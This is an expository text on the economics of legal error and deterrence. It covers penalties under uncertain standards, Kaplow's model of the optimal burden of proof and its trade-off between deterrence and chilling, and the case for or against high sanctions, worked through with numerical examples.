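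The usual rule fails because it applies one multiplier to everybody. It would work if the court recalculated the multiplier for each defendant, since each would then expect to pay exactly the cost of the harm they did. But a careful firm could then pay more than a careless one. In Craswell's toxic-waste example, a careless firm with a 25% chance of being liable would pay four times $6 million, or $24 million. A careful firm with a 10% chance would pay ten times $5 million, or $50 million. Craswell notes that people may find it unjust to punish the careful firm more, and may take the wrong moral lesson.

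A multiplier of four for both firms over-deters, even though it is right for the careless firm and too low for the careful one. The careless firm expects to pay $60,000 and the careful one $20,000, so the precaution saves a firm $40,000 in expected payments, four times what the precaution is worth.

The constant fine, which extends the formula for two choices, equals the extra harm from a slightly worse act divided by the extra chance of paying. The less the chance of liability depends on behavior, the higher the right fine, so the theory does not imply that uncertainty always requires smaller penalties. If each extra ton added only two percentage points to the factory's chance of liability, the fine would have to be 500, well above the 200 under the usual rule.

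The corrected penalties are harder to calculate than the usual ones because they also require an estimate of how the chance of liability would change if the defendant behaved slightly better or worse. Craswell admits that this estimate is often hard to obtain.

They also leave a problem with the activity level. With the multiplier of 2/3, the factory expects to pay about 33 for doing 100 of harm. It chooses the right amount of pollution once it is operating, but too many factories may open.

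### Penalties that jump at a line

Under full damages, the penalty jumps at the legal limit. A factory just below the limit pays nothing, and one just above it pays for all the harm it has done. The jump causes no problem if everyone knows the limit and courts apply it without error. When the limit is uncertain, a bigger jump gives people a stronger reason to stay well below where they think it might be. This incentive towards excessive care equals F′ multiplied by the size of the jump.

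One solution is to make the jump smaller. In the factory example, the right starting penalty is 50, half the jump under full damages. Developers who use flags in AI training can likewise choose between a penalty that jumps at the evidence threshold and one that rises gradually with the classifier's score.

Lawmakers could also move the limit. Suppose the limits courts might apply are spread evenly over a ten-ton range, with the best level in the middle. If lawmakers relaxed the standard by five tons, a factory at the best level would never be liable, and full damages would no longer cause over-compliance. Similarly, Craswell argues that penalties reserved for gross negligence or reckless disregard for safety could in theory rise indefinitely without causing excessive care, as long as no court could mistake efficient behavior for such conduct.

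When the limit changes, behavior usually changes in the same direction, but by less. Calfee and Craswell find a possible exception under full damages, when a factory pollutes more than the nominal limit allows and courts' decisions cluster tightly around that limit. A stricter limit puts the factory further from the range in which a small improvement could change the verdict, so it may pollute even more.

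### Limits of the model

People in the model are risk neutral. Calfee and Craswell argue in an appendix that people who dislike risk have a stronger motive to over-comply under full damages, because they will pay more to reduce the chance of a large loss. The penalties in the table would then be too high for them.

The model also assumes that all defendants have the same costs and do the same harm, so that a single level of care is best for everyone. Bubb and Dari-Mattiacci (2024), in *Differentiation through Legal Uncertainty*, let the cost of care vary from person to person, while the court applies one standard, set at the best level for someone with average costs. If people know the standard, most of them do exactly what it requires, so those with low costs take too little care and many with high costs take too much. When the standard is uncertain, people with low costs take more care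 than it requires and people with high costs take less. The average person exceeds the standard if the uncertainty is not too large.

Someone with low precaution costs ought to exceed a standard designed for the average person, so doing more than the law requires isn't always excessive care. In Bubb and Dari-Mattiacci's simulation, a little uncertainty raises the combined cost of accidents and precautions. More uncertainty lowers it almost to the ideal, and still more raises it again because people lose the incentive to take care. These results depend on the simulation's cost functions, but they show that uncertainty about a crude standard can be useful.

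In the model, a court finds a defendant either liable or not, and a fixed rule sets the amount owed. Some courts make defendants pay a share of the harm that grows with their fault. Calfee and Craswell point out that F can stand for this share, in which case both forces remain. The amount may also depend on how well the defendant behaved. In another of Craswell's examples, both firms have a 25% chance of being liable, but the court charges the careless firm $5 million and gives the careful one the benefit of the doubt, charging it $1 million. The precaution again saves the firm $10,000, the right amount, even though both firms pay less than the harm they did.

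People respond to their perceived chance of liability, which may differ from the true one. When extra care lowers that perceived chance, the model predicts behavior like defensive medicine, in which doctors order tests mainly to protect themselves from lawsuits. But Schwartz surveyed the literature in 1998 and found no evidence of how often courts made such errors or how people responded to them.

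## Theory: choosing how much evidence to require

Most of the models so far treat the chance of a mistake as outside the authorities' control, but a court can change it by requiring more or less evidence. The best evidence threshold depends on how much chilling of lawful behavior a stricter one would prevent and how much deterrence it would lose.

*On the Optimal Burden of Proof* (Kaplow 2011) models how much evidence to require. Earlier economic models of the burden of proof considered deterrence but not the chilling of legitimate behavior. Including chilling changes both the best evidence threshold and the case for high sanctions.

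### Kaplow's model

In the model, some people have an opportunity to commit a harmful act, and others have an opportunity to do something benign that looks like it. Opportunities for the benign act are γ (gamma) times as common as opportunities for the harmful one. Acts that nobody would confuse with the harmful one don't count. Under a speeding law, the benign acts might include driving close to the speed limit but not staying at home.

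Everyone who acts gains b, which varies from person to person. The harmful act also does harm h to others. The authorities spend e on enforcement, which lets them examine a fraction π of all acts, harmful and benign alike. Each examination produces evidence, summarized by a single number, x. Harmful acts tend to produce higher values of x than benign acts, but the two ranges overlap. The authorities impose the sanction s if x is above the threshold, xT.

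Let pH be the chance that a harmful act leads to the sanction once the authorities examine it, and pB the same chance for a benign act. Then pB is the false-positive rate and 1 − pH is the false-negative rate. (In Lando and Mungan's formula, pH instead meant the chance that a harmful act leads to a judgment.) A higher threshold lowers both pH and pB.

The expected sanctions for the two kinds of act are

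bH = π × pH × s

bB = π × pB × s

A risk-neutral person commits the harmful act only if it brings a gain above bH, and the benign act only if it brings a gain above bB. Social welfare is

W = ∫ (b − h) fH(b) db + γ ∫ b fB(b) db − e

Here fH and fB describe how many people have each level of gain. The integral with h adds up gains minus harm for everyone who still commits the harmful act (those with gains above bH). The other integral adds up the gains of everyone who still commits the benign act (those with gains above bB). The formula then subtracts the cost of enforcement.

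The sum excludes the sanction itself, because a fine is only a transfer. A mistaken fine therefore counts as a loss only if the prospect of it deters someone from a benign act.

### Balancing deterrence against chilling

Suppose the authorities lower the threshold slightly. Both pH and pB rise, so some people give up harmful acts and others give up benign ones. At the best threshold the benefit and the cost of this change are equal:

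fH(bH) × (h − bH) = γ × PB′ × fB(bB) × bB

The left side is the value of the extra deterrence:

- fH(bH) is the concentration of people whose gain from the harmful act is close to the expected sanction. A slightly higher expected sanction would deter them.
- h − bH is what society gains from deterring one of them, which is the harm avoided minus the gain that person gives up.

The right side is the cost of the extra chilling:

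- γ is the relative frequency of opportunities for the benign act.
- PB′ is the rise in pB that comes with each unit rise in pH. If it is 0.5, punishing ten more of every 100 guilty people examined means punishing five more of every 100 innocent people examined.
- fB(bB) is the concentration of people who are close to giving up the benign act.
- bB is what society loses when one of them does. Society loses the person's whole gain, because the act did no harm.

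PB′ depends on the strength of borderline evidence. Kaplow (2013), in *Likelihood Ratio Tests and Legal Decision Rules*, measures strength by the likelihood ratio, which is how often harmful acts produce the evidence divided by how often benign acts do. If one harmful act in 100 and one benign act in 1,000 would produce the evidence, its likelihood ratio is 10. PB′ is one divided by the likelihood ratio at the threshold, so it is 0.1 if this evidence is at the threshold.

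Kaplow (2012), in *Burden of Proof*, a longer article for lawyers, illustrates the trade-off with numbers. Suppose a lower evidence threshold raises the expected sanction on a harmful act from 100 to 110, and the act does 300 of harm. The people it deters would have gained about 105 each, so society gains about 195 per act deterred. If the expected sanction on a benign act rises from 10 to 12, society loses only about 11 for each benign act that people give up. The change is worthwhile as long as it chills fewer than about 18 benign acts for each harmful act it deters. But if the expected sanction on benign acts rose from 60 to 62 instead, three or four chilled acts for each harmful act deterred would cancel the benefit.

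The loss from chilling is positive as long as some benign acts are at risk, so h must be greater than bH at the best threshold. Society should therefore leave some people undeterred even though their acts do more harm than good. This would be true even if policing cost nothing.

Finding the best threshold also requires knowing how pB changes with pH. Kaplow uses the form pB = pH^α, where a larger α means more accurate evidence. Suppose α is 2, the authorities examine 10% of acts, the sanction is 1,000 and the harm is 100. Suppose also that gains from both kinds of act are spread evenly between 0 and 200, and that there are two benign opportunities for every harmful one.

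The best threshold then gives a pH of 0.5 and a pB of 0.25. The expected sanction is 50 for a harmful act and 25 for a benign one. Deterring one more harmful act is worth 100 − 50 = 50 to society, but it also chills two benign acts worth 25 each, so the gain equals the loss.

Better evidence can both increase deterrence and reduce chilling. If α were 3, the best pH would rise to about 0.59 and the best pB would fall to about 0.20. But Kaplow finds no general rule for whether more accurate evidence calls for a stricter or laxer threshold.

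The loss also depends on how many people bear the risk of mistakes. With an expected sanction of 25, 125 of every 1,000 people give up the benign act, at an average loss of 12.5 each. Suppose the same total risk fell on only 500 of the 1,000, at twice the rate. Those 500 would face an expected sanction of 50, and 125 of them would give up the act, at an average loss of 25 each, so the total loss would double. Kaplow compares this to a tax, which usually does more damage when it falls on half as many people at twice the rate.

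### Two simpler rules

Many earlier models let people decide only whether to commit the harmful act, so they include no useful activity to chill. Mistakes matter in these models, as in Polinsky and Shavell's formula, only because they narrow the gap between pH and pB, so the best threshold maximizes that gap. Kaplow (2011) explains in *Optimal Proof Burdens, Deterrence, and the Chilling of Desirable Behavior* that the gap is widest when PB′ = 1, meaning that guilty and innocent people are equally likely to produce borderline evidence. The amount of harm does not affect this threshold. If pB is the square of pH, for example, the gap is always widest when pH is 0.5.

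American civil courts use a different rule. They hold a defendant liable if it is more likely than not that the defendant did what the plaintiff alleges, a standard that lawyers call the preponderance of the evidence. Taken literally, this depends on the base rate as well as the evidence. In the notation of the model, the threshold that satisfies it is the one at which

1 − FH(bH) = γ × PB′ × [1 − FB(bB)]

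where 1 − FH(bH) is the share of people who commit the harmful act when they have the opportunity, and 1 − FB(bB) is the same share for the benign act. Neither the harm nor the value of the benign acts appears in this equation. It also depends on how many people act, whereas the best threshold depends on how many would change their minds.

Demougin and Fluet (2002) nevertheless concluded in *Preponderance of Evidence* that the preponderance standard gives people the strongest incentive to take care. Kaplow objects that results of this kind come from one-decision models in which the court ignores base rates and asks only whether guilty people are more likely than innocent people to produce such evidence. He argues that this differs from the "more likely than not" rule as people usually understand it.

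The numerical example shows how far apart the rules can be. The sanction is still 1,000, and the authorities still examine 10% of acts:

| Benign opportunities per harmful one | Harm | Best pH | pH with the widest gap | pH under "more likely than not" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 100 | 0.68 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 100 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.23 |
| 50 | 100 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.01 |
| 2 | 500 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.23 |

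Convicting whenever guilt is more likely than not is too lax when benign opportunities are rare, because almost any evidence then meets the standard, and it lets off nearly everyone when they are common. Choosing the evidence threshold that gives the widest gap is right in only one case, and only by coincidence.

When the harm is 500, the best policy in the model is to punish everyone the authorities examine, whatever the evidence. This result depends on the assumption that no one has the opportunity for both a harmful act and a benign one. If people could choose between the two, as Png's motorcyclists can, punishing everyone would remove their reason to choose the benign act. Kaplow acknowledges that chilling does more damage when people who give up a benign act may turn to a harmful one.

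Even the moderate thresholds in the table may seem unacceptable. With two benign opportunities per harmful one and a harm of 100, the best threshold punishes about 44 innocent people for every 38 guilty ones. The model allows this because it assigns no social loss to fines. Someone who thinks punishing the innocent is wrong in itself would want to count each mistaken sanction as a loss. *Deterrence vs Judicial Error*, which compares legal systems, offers a similar explanation for the higher standard of proof in continental European civil cases. Courts there may give up some deterrence to make fewer mistakes.

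Other models also support a standard stricter than "more likely than not." In *The Optimal Standard of Proof with Adjudication Avoidance*, Mungan (2020) points out that both guilty and innocent people may spend money to avoid an audit. They spend less if an audit is less likely to end in a conviction, so the best standard is stricter than the one that maximizes deterrence. Mungan and Wright reach the same conclusion for antitrust cases, assuming that preventing useful competition does more damage than allowing anticompetitive conduct.

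Kaplow's rule is hard to apply because it requires estimating how many people are close to changing their behavior. He admits this, but replies that the "more likely than not" rule requires nearly all the same information. The base rate among people who come before a court depends on how many people the law has deterred and chilled. Finding the best threshold requires only one more fact, the amount of harm, which courts often have to estimate anyway when they set damages.

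### Why stricter proof can punish more innocent people

Requiring more evidence lowers the chance that an innocent person whom the authorities examine will be sanctioned. But it also encourages more people to engage in the benign act, so the authorities examine more innocent people, and the total number of mistaken sanctions can rise.

Suppose 1,000 people would each gain 50 from a benign act. The sanction is 1,000, the authorities examine 10% of acts, and pB is again the square of pH. With a lax threshold that gives a pH of 0.8, the expected sanction on the benign act is 64, so nobody commits it and no innocent person is punished. If the authorities raise the threshold until pH is 0.6, the expected sanction falls to 36 and all 1,000 people act. The authorities examine 100 of them and punish 36.

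Suppose another 1,000 people could commit an act that does 100 of harm, and their gains from it are spread evenly from 0 to 200. The stricter threshold raises the number who commit the act from 600 to 700. The authorities used to punish 48 people, all guilty. They now punish 78, of whom 36 are innocent.

Society gains 50,000 from the benign acts and loses only 3,000 from the additional harmful ones, even though the system has become much less accurate by the usual measures. The innocent people are also better off on average, because each chose to accept a small risk of a fine in return for a gain of 50.

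Kaplow shows that a stricter threshold increases the number of innocent people punished if

bB × fB(bB) > 1 − FB(bB)

If gains are spread evenly from zero upward, this means the law must already have deterred more than half of the benign acts. The effect is therefore most likely where the threat of mistaken punishment has nearly ended a lawful activity.

The same effect complicates the "more likely than not" rule. In the example, a borderline defendant is certainly guilty under the lax threshold, because no innocent people act. Under the stricter threshold, the chance of guilt falls to 37%. A court that demanded stronger evidence to make its convictions more reliable would instead make them less reliable. Kaplow adds that several thresholds may satisfy the rule, or none.

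The share of punished people who are guilty is also a poor measure of how well a system works. Kaplow imagines a city where the police ticket parked cars at random and a judge upholds half the tickets by flipping a coin. Paying the meter gives no protection, so nobody pays, and everyone ticketed is guilty. If a law instead deters almost everyone from a harmful act without discouraging a very common benign one, most of the few people it punishes may be innocent.

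### Why mistakes can favor higher sanctions

When the authorities can set both the sanction and the evidence threshold, a higher sanction lets them demand stronger evidence without losing deterrence. The danger of punishing innocent people is therefore not necessarily a reason for milder sanctions.

Suppose again that the authorities examine 10% of acts and that pB is the square of pH. They raise the sanction from 1,000 to 2,000 and then to 4,000, and each time they raise the threshold enough to keep the expected sanction on harmful acts at 80:

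| Sanction | pH | pB | Expected sanction, harmful act | Expected sanction, benign act | Value of benign acts lost per 1,000 opportunities |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.8 | 0.64 | 80 | 64 | 10,240 |
| 2,000 | 0.4 | 0.16 | 80 | 32 | 2,560 |
| 4,000 | 0.2 | 0.04 | 80 | 16 | 640 |

The last column assumes that gains from the benign act are spread evenly from 0 to 200. Each time the sanction doubles, the expected sanction on benign acts halves, and the loss from chilling falls by three-quarters.

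This works because borderline cases include a larger share of innocent people than strong cases do. When pH falls from 0.8 to 0.4, the authorities let off another 40 of every 100 guilty people they examine and another 48 of every 100 innocent people. Doubling the sanction then restores the burden on guilty people to its original level. The burden on innocent people, which had fallen to a quarter of its original level, rises only to half.

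With the highest sanction in the table, four in five of the guilty people examined go free, and the few innocent people who are punished pay four times as much. People deciding whether to act are better off, because a 0.4% chance of losing 4,000 costs less on average than a 6.4% chance of losing 1,000. This comparison depends on people being risk neutral.

The authorities may use some of the benefit of a higher sanction to improve deterrence, rather than all of it to reduce chilling. In the earlier example with two benign opportunities per harmful one and a harm of 100, the best expected sanctions were 50 for the harmful act and 25 for the benign one. If the sanction rises to 4,000 and the authorities choose the best threshold again, the expected sanction for the harmful act rises to about 85, which improves deterrence, and the one for the benign act falls to about 18, which reduces chilling.

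The authorities could raise the threshold by just as much if they doubled the share of acts they examined instead of doubling the sanction. But policing costs money, while a larger fine costs nothing in the model. Kaplow describes his result as a new version of Becker's argument for the highest possible fine, in which a higher fine spares benign acts instead of saving money on policing.

In general, the result requires PB′ to be greater than pB / pH, meaning that a slightly lower threshold must raise the innocent person's risk by a larger proportion than the guilty person's. Kaplow shows that this holds whenever the authorities have chosen the best combination of threshold and policing. Otherwise, they could save money by lowering the threshold and cutting policing, without chilling additional benign acts.

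The argument also weakens the earlier explanation for small littering fines, that general police patrols already catch many people dropping litter. Kaplow replies that some people who drop nothing will look as though they did. Society could protect them by requiring overwhelming evidence of littering, and punish those convicted as harshly as possible.

Kaplow doesn't recommend this as a policy. He says he has shown only that mistakes provide no simple, strong reason for low sanctions, not that the best sanctions are maximal. Any reason for low sanctions would have to come from more complicated effects of mistakes or from something other than mistakes.

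### Where the argument fails

The model so far describes monitoring, in which police patrols or security guards watch for harmful acts. A guard costs the same whether one shoplifter appears or five. Other methods of enforcement have different costs and affect innocent people differently.

**Investigation.** After a burglary or a murder, the authorities know that somebody has done harm and try to find out who. They may accuse an innocent person, but only if someone else has committed the crime. Becker's argument can fail here, because cutting the budget may reduce a guilty person's chance of being taken to court proportionally more than an innocent person's. Suppose that halving spending on investigations cuts the real offender's chance of being taken to court from 40% to 20%, but an innocent person's only from 2% to 1.5%. If the sanction doubles to keep deterrence constant, the innocent person's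 expected sanction rises by half.

Kaplow's own argument is also not guaranteed to hold under investigation. Under monitoring, it follows from the fact that the authorities have chosen the best policy, but under investigation one has to assume that evidence becomes more discriminating as the threshold rises. If pB is the square of pH, for example, raising both the sanction and the threshold still reduces chilling.

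Deterrence is also worth more when crimes are investigated, because each crime prevented avoids the cost of an inquiry and the risk that it will end in a mistake. It can therefore be right to deter some people who would gain more from the crime than the victim would lose. This would look like over-deterrence if only the victim's loss were counted.

For the same reason, stricter proof can lead to more wrongful convictions even if no benign acts were deterred before. Suppose 1,000 burglaries lead the police to charge 100 innocent people, and courts convict 20% of them. A stricter standard cuts this rate to 15%, but burglaries rise to 1,600 because offenders have less to fear. The police now charge 160 innocent people, and courts convict 24 of them rather than 20. Kaplow thinks such an increase is most plausible when the standard is already high.

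**Auditing.** Tax authorities and health inspectors examine a share of all activity, so they have more to inspect when people commit more benign acts, and each inspection costs money. When the sanction in the table rises from 1,000 to 2,000, 160 more people per 1,000 opportunities commit the benign act, gaining 48 each on average. At an audit rate of 10%, this requires 16 more audits. If an audit costs more than 480, the extra audits cost more than these people gain. Chilling can then be useful, as when a dangerous activity is too small in scale to justify the cost of inspecting it.

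Prison, unlike a fine, is itself a loss to society. Suppose again that 1,000 people would each gain 50 from a benign act, and that the sanction rises from 1,000 to 2,000 as in the table. The expected sanction on the benign act falls from 64 to 32, so all of them now act, for a total gain of 50,000. But they also receive 32,000 of mistaken punishment, whereas before they were deterred and received none. If society loses more than about 1.56 per unit of punishment, counting both the prisoner's loss and the expense of the prison, the change does more harm than good.

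Rizzolli and Saraceno (2013) find that a wrongful conviction adds to the cost of punishment while a wrongful acquittal reduces it, which seems to favor stricter proof in criminal cases. In Kaplow's model, however, costly punishment could raise or lower the best threshold. A stricter threshold punishes a smaller share of the people examined, but more people then commit both harmful and benign acts. The effect is also ambiguous if society attaches a special cost to punishing the innocent.

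**Evidence that stops improving.** Even under monitoring with costless fines, the argument depends on stronger evidence being better at separating the guilty from the innocent. Suppose that pB is always 0.2 times pH, however high the threshold:

| Sanction | pH | pB | Expected sanction, harmful act | Expected sanction, benign act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.8 | 0.16 | 80 | 16 |
| 2,000 | 0.4 | 0.08 | 80 | 16 |
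| 4,000 | 0.2 | 0.04 | 80 | 16 |

Raising the threshold now lets off guilty and innocent people in the same proportion, so it has the same effect on behavior as examining fewer people at random. Because examining fewer people also saves money, the authorities should keep the threshold low and cut policing instead. Becker's argument could still justify a high sanction, but a reduction in chilling could not.

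Real evidence probably lies between these two cases. Kaplow's 2013 article notes that the likelihood ratio can in principle rise without limit, but that error and deception make it hard to imagine evidence that rules out innocence completely. Suppose a laboratory swaps one in every 100 innocent people's samples with a guilty person's. A perfect match would then be at most 100 times as common among guilty people as among innocent ones. A stricter threshold would filter out weak matches, but pB could never fall below 1% of pH. Once swapped samples were the only remaining source of false matches, higher sanctions and stricter proof would not protect innocent people any further.

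## Theory: when false positives lower the best penalty and when they do not

Kaplow's case for high sanctions assumes that the enforcer can demand stronger evidence or cut policing as the sanction rises, but many enforcers can do neither. A legislature may set an agency's budget and the courts may set its standard of proof, so the agency chooses only the size of the penalty. False positives can then make the best penalty much lower, if they expose enough harmless acts to punishment.

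### When only the penalty can change

Kaplow takes the sanction as given for most of his analysis. The derivation below is therefore not his, though it starts from his welfare function. Raising the sanction by one unit raises the expected sanction by π × pH for a harmful act and by π × pB for a benign one. At the best sanction, the gain from extra deterrence equals the loss from extra chilling:

pH × fH(bH) × (h − bH) = γ × pB × fB(bB) × bB

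If gains from both kinds of act range evenly over the same wide interval, fH and fB are equal and cancel out. Substituting π × pH × s for bH and π × pB × s for bB then gives

s = [h / (π × pH)] ÷ [1 + γ(pB / pH)²]

The first bracket is the usual rule, harm divided by the probability of the sanction. The second bracket corrects for chilling. The false-positive rate is squared because a higher rate has two effects: each increase in the sanction leads more people to give up the benign act, and those on the point of giving it up lose more by doing so.

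Suppose an act causes harm of 100, and there are 1,000 opportunities to commit it, with gains from 0 to 200. The authorities check everyone, and their detector flags 80% of harmful acts and 10% of benign ones. The table compares the best sanction with the 125 that the usual rule recommends, showing society's gain from each relative to no sanction.

| Benign opportunities per harmful one | Best sanction | Society's gain from the best sanction | Society's gain from a sanction of 125 |
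|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 125 | 25,000 | 25,000 |
| 1 | 123 | 24,600 | 24,600 |
| 50 | 70 | 14,000 | 5,500 |
| 500 | 14 | 2,800 | −170,300 |

Chilling hardly affects the best sanction when benign opportunities are no more common than harmful ones. But when benign opportunities are 500 times as common, a sanction of 125 is far worse than none. It prevents 500 harmful acts, for a gain of 25,000, but leads about 31,000 people to give up benign acts worth 195,000 in total. If gains from the acts are evenly spread, any sanction more than twice the best one is worse than none, until it is high enough to deter nearly everyone from one of the acts.

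Concentrating the false positives on fewer people lowers the best sanction further. If the false positives in the third row fell on half as many people at twice the rate, the best sanction would drop from 70 to 49.

For the same detector, Polinsky and Shavell's formula gives a fine of 142.9, because it assumes that people who don't offend still risk being fined by mistake. Here they can avoid that risk by doing nothing, so false positives don't weaken deterrence and matter only because they chill lawful activity.

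The result also depends on how many people are close to giving up the benign act. When the sanction is 125, people who do the act face an expected sanction of 12.5. If the act is worth at least 20 to everyone who does it, nobody gives it up, and the best sanction remains 125 however common the act is.

Unlike Kaplow's model, *Unexpected Effects of Expected Sanctions* (Dari-Mattiacci and Raskolnikov, 2020) lets the same person obey, disobey or leave the activity. It finds that a higher penalty can then reduce the number of people who obey.

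An example adapted from theirs has 1,000 landlords subject to a law against housing discrimination. The cost of obeying varies among landlords and is spread evenly between $0 and $1,000. Before that cost, renting out property is worth $1,500 to 100 of the landlords and $500 to the other 900. Inspectors check every landlord and reach the wrong conclusion a quarter of the time.

With a $1,000 penalty, 50 of the high-profit landlords obey and 50 disobey. Only 225 of the low-profit landlords stay in business, and all of them obey. If the penalty doubles, all the high-profit landlords obey but all the low-profit ones leave, because the fine they can expect to pay by mistake now equals their whole $500 profit. The number who obey falls from 275 to 100.

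Doubling the penalty also eliminates 50 violations, at a cost of about $122,000 in lost lawful business and extra compliance spending. It is therefore worthwhile if each violation does more than about $2,440 of harm.

### When policing can change too

The formula for the best sanction determines only the product of the sanction and the share of acts checked. In the third row of the first table, the best sanction is 70 if the authorities check every act and about 700 if they check one in ten. Because fewer checks cost less, Becker's argument for the maximum sanction still applies.

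False positives still lower the best expected sanction, but the authorities reduce it by checking fewer people. Kaplow proves that enforcement spending should fall as opportunities for the benign act become more common. If the authorities can also change the evidence threshold, his argument for raising the threshold and the sanction together also suggests setting the sanction at its maximum.

Both arguments can fail when the authorities investigate known crimes. Becker's can also fail when the state rewards compliance and lets people stay out of the scheme. Dari-Mattiacci and Raskolnikov's *Optimal Regulatory Enforcement* finds that the maximum sanction may then not be best, and that more frequent checks may go together with higher sanctions instead of replacing them.

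Otherwise, false positives give an enforcer who can freely cut policing a reason to lower the penalty only if one large mistaken penalty does more damage than several small ones adding up to the same amount. The most familiar reason it might is that people are risk-averse.

### Innocent people who dislike risk

Block and Sidak (1980), in *The Cost of Antitrust Deterrence*, ask whether the state should deter price fixing with enormous penalties that it almost never imposes. They reject several common objections, including the one about risk. If only price fixers face the penalty, they argue, it discourages nothing useful. But they accept the objection that courts make mistakes. Innocent companies may look like a cartel when they submit identical sealed bids for a standard product or cooperate to cut costs.

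Polinsky and Shavell argue that these mistakes make lower sanctions desirable because innocent people dislike risk. Suppose a million law-abiding people each own $100,000, and their satisfaction from wealth rises with its square root, a common way to model dislike of risk. The detector flags 1% of the innocent people it checks. The three policies below deter offenders about equally.

| Fine | Share of people checked | Burden on innocent people | Fines they pay | Loss to society |
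|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | 100% | $10.0 million | $10.0 million | $0.02 million |
| $10,000 | 9.8% | $10.0 million | $9.8 million | $0.3 million |
| $100,000 | 0.5% | $10.0 million | $5.0 million | $5.0 million |

The burden is the amount innocent people would pay to be rid of the risk of being wrongly fined. With a $1,000 fine, the state collects almost all of this burden as revenue, so society loses very little. With a $100,000 fine, half of the burden is anxiety about ruin, which benefits nobody.

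Whether this justifies a lower fine depends on the cost of policing. If each check costs $20, the $10,000 fine has the lowest total cost of the three, at $2.2 million including the checks. If each check costs $100, the maximum fine still has the lowest total cost, at $5.5 million.

The argument doesn't apply to prison, because imprisonment raises no revenue that the state could lose. Polinsky and Shavell find that, even with mistaken convictions, the best prison term is still the maximum if people are risk neutral or dislike risk. Suppose people consider a ten-year term at least twice as bad as a five-year term. The state can then raise the term from five years to ten and cut detection by half or more without weakening deterrence, so innocent people as a group spend no more time in prison than before. If the first few years are the worst part of a sentence, the best term is generally shorter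 than the maximum.

### When punishing the innocent is a cost in itself

Someone who thinks punishing the innocent is wrong may want to count an extra loss for every mistaken sanction. If only the penalty can change, even a small extra loss greatly lowers the best sanction. In the example with 50 benign opportunities per harmful one, an extra loss of 5 cents per dollar of mistaken fines cuts the best sanction from 70 to about 28, and an extra loss of 8 cents cuts it to zero. The effect is this large because innocent people pay about eight times as much in fines as guilty people do.

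The effect reverses once the sanction has deterred more than half of the people from the benign act, for the same reason that a stricter standard of proof can then result in more innocent people being punished. Kaplow similarly finds that costly sanctions could justify either more policing or less.

If the authorities can also cut policing, even this extra cost doesn't justify a sanction below the maximum. Doubling the sanction and halving the number of checks leaves total mistaken punishment unchanged, as Kaplow points out for costly sanctions under monitoring. This assumes that doubling the sanction exactly doubles its cost to society.

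Rasmusen (1995), in *How Optimal Penalties Change with the Amount of Harm*, gives an example in which the probability of conviction is fixed and each crime creates a risk that a court will convict the wrong person. The cost of this risk rises with the square of the penalty and falls with the care that courts take. This cost includes the suffering of people wrongly convicted, other people's fear of being wrongly convicted, the useful acts they give up and the public's unease. Punishing the guilty costs nothing in the model, so without false convictions the penalty should be as high as possible.

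In the example, the best penalty jumps from 3.2 to 21.9 when the harm from a crime increases from 15 to 16, rather than rising in proportion to the harm. Rasmusen assumes that a small penalty deters casual offenders and a very large one also deters serious offenders, while anything in between achieves little more than the small one. For minor crimes, it is better to tolerate the serious offenders than to impose heavy penalties on innocent people. For sufficiently harmful crimes, deterring the serious offenders becomes worthwhile. The number of crimes then falls from about 66 to 4, although the cost of false convictions and court care rises from about 17 to 524 per crime.

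Rasmusen chose the numbers to produce this jump and says only that such jumps are possible. The squared cost matters more for the general argument. In this example, doubling the penalty and halving the number of convictions would double the cost of false convictions, so Becker's argument would no longer automatically lead to the maximum penalty.

The expense and suffering that punishment causes may affect the standard of proof instead of the penalty. In Rizzolli and Saraceno's model in *Better that ten guilty persons escape*, the authorities can change only the standard. Tightening it slightly from the level that maximizes deterrence raises the acquittal rate by the same amount for guilty and innocent people, so deterrence stays the same. But the state punishes fewer people, which reduces expense and suffering, so the best standard is always stricter than the one that maximizes deterrence.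 The gap is wide when the expense and suffering are large compared with the harm from the crime. Rizzolli and Saraceno suggest that this is why administrative penalties require less proof than prison sentences.

Rizzolli and Saraceno reach a clearer answer than Kaplow because, in their model, a person's chance of arrest does not depend on what that person does, and there is no useful activity to give up. Their conclusion is therefore more convincing for innocent people who cannot avoid scrutiny than for those who can avoid it by giving something up.

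### Juries that resist harsh penalties

Andreoni (1991), in *Reasonable Doubt and the Optimal Magnitude of Fines*, argues that when the law requires proof beyond reasonable doubt, courts become less likely to convict as the penalty rises. Suppose they convict 80% of guilty defendants when the fine is $1,000, but only 15% when it is $4,000. The expected fine at trial falls from $800 to $600, so the harsher penalty encourages crime. Andreoni concludes that fines should rise with the seriousness of the offense instead of being set at the maximum for every offense.

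English history supports the idea that juries respond in this way. Bindler and Hjalmarsson (2018), in *How Punishment Severity Affects Jury Verdicts*, studied cases at London's Old Bailey criminal court from 1772 to 1871. During this period England abolished the death penalty for many offenses, and the American Revolution temporarily stopped the transportation of convicts overseas. Abolishing the death penalty raised the chance of conviction by 22 percentage points, and the halt to transportation by about 5 points, according to the American Economic Association's *Fitting the punishment to the crime* (2018). The increases lasted, but they don't show how many of the additional people convicted were guilty.

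A jury that demands more proof when the penalty is higher may be doing what Kaplow's model recommends. The higher penalty backfires only if the conviction rate falls enough to lower the expected sanction, as in the example, where a fourfold increase in the fine cut convictions by more than three-quarters. Andreoni's argument also requires a decision-maker who takes the penalty into account, so it does not apply to a speed camera, which flags the same drivers whatever the fine.

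### Sentences for people who always reoffend

Prison can prevent crime even if nobody fears it, because prisoners cannot commit crimes against the public. Guerra and Nilssen (2022), in *Optimal sentencing with recurring crimes and adjudication errors*, isolate this effect. In their model, some people commit a crime in every period when they are free, and the rest never do. A longer sentence prevents more crimes but keeps more innocent people in prison.

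Let ν be the share of criminals in the population, p the chance of arrest in each period, n the length of the sentence, α the false-positive rate and β the false-negative rate. In the long run, the number of crimes per period, as a share of the population, is

ν / [1 + np(1 − β)]

and the share of the population who are innocent and in prison is

αnp(1 − ν) / (1 + αnp)

The best sentence minimizes the total harm from crime and from imprisoning innocent people. Suppose ν, p, α and β are all 5%, the values Guerra and Nilssen use in a footnote. If a crime does twice as much harm to society as keeping an innocent person in prison for one period, the best sentence is about 9.4 periods. It cuts crime by 31%, and about 2.3% of innocent people are in prison at any time. The best sentence falls to 6.7 periods if the false-positive rate rises to 6%, and to zero if it rises to 10%.

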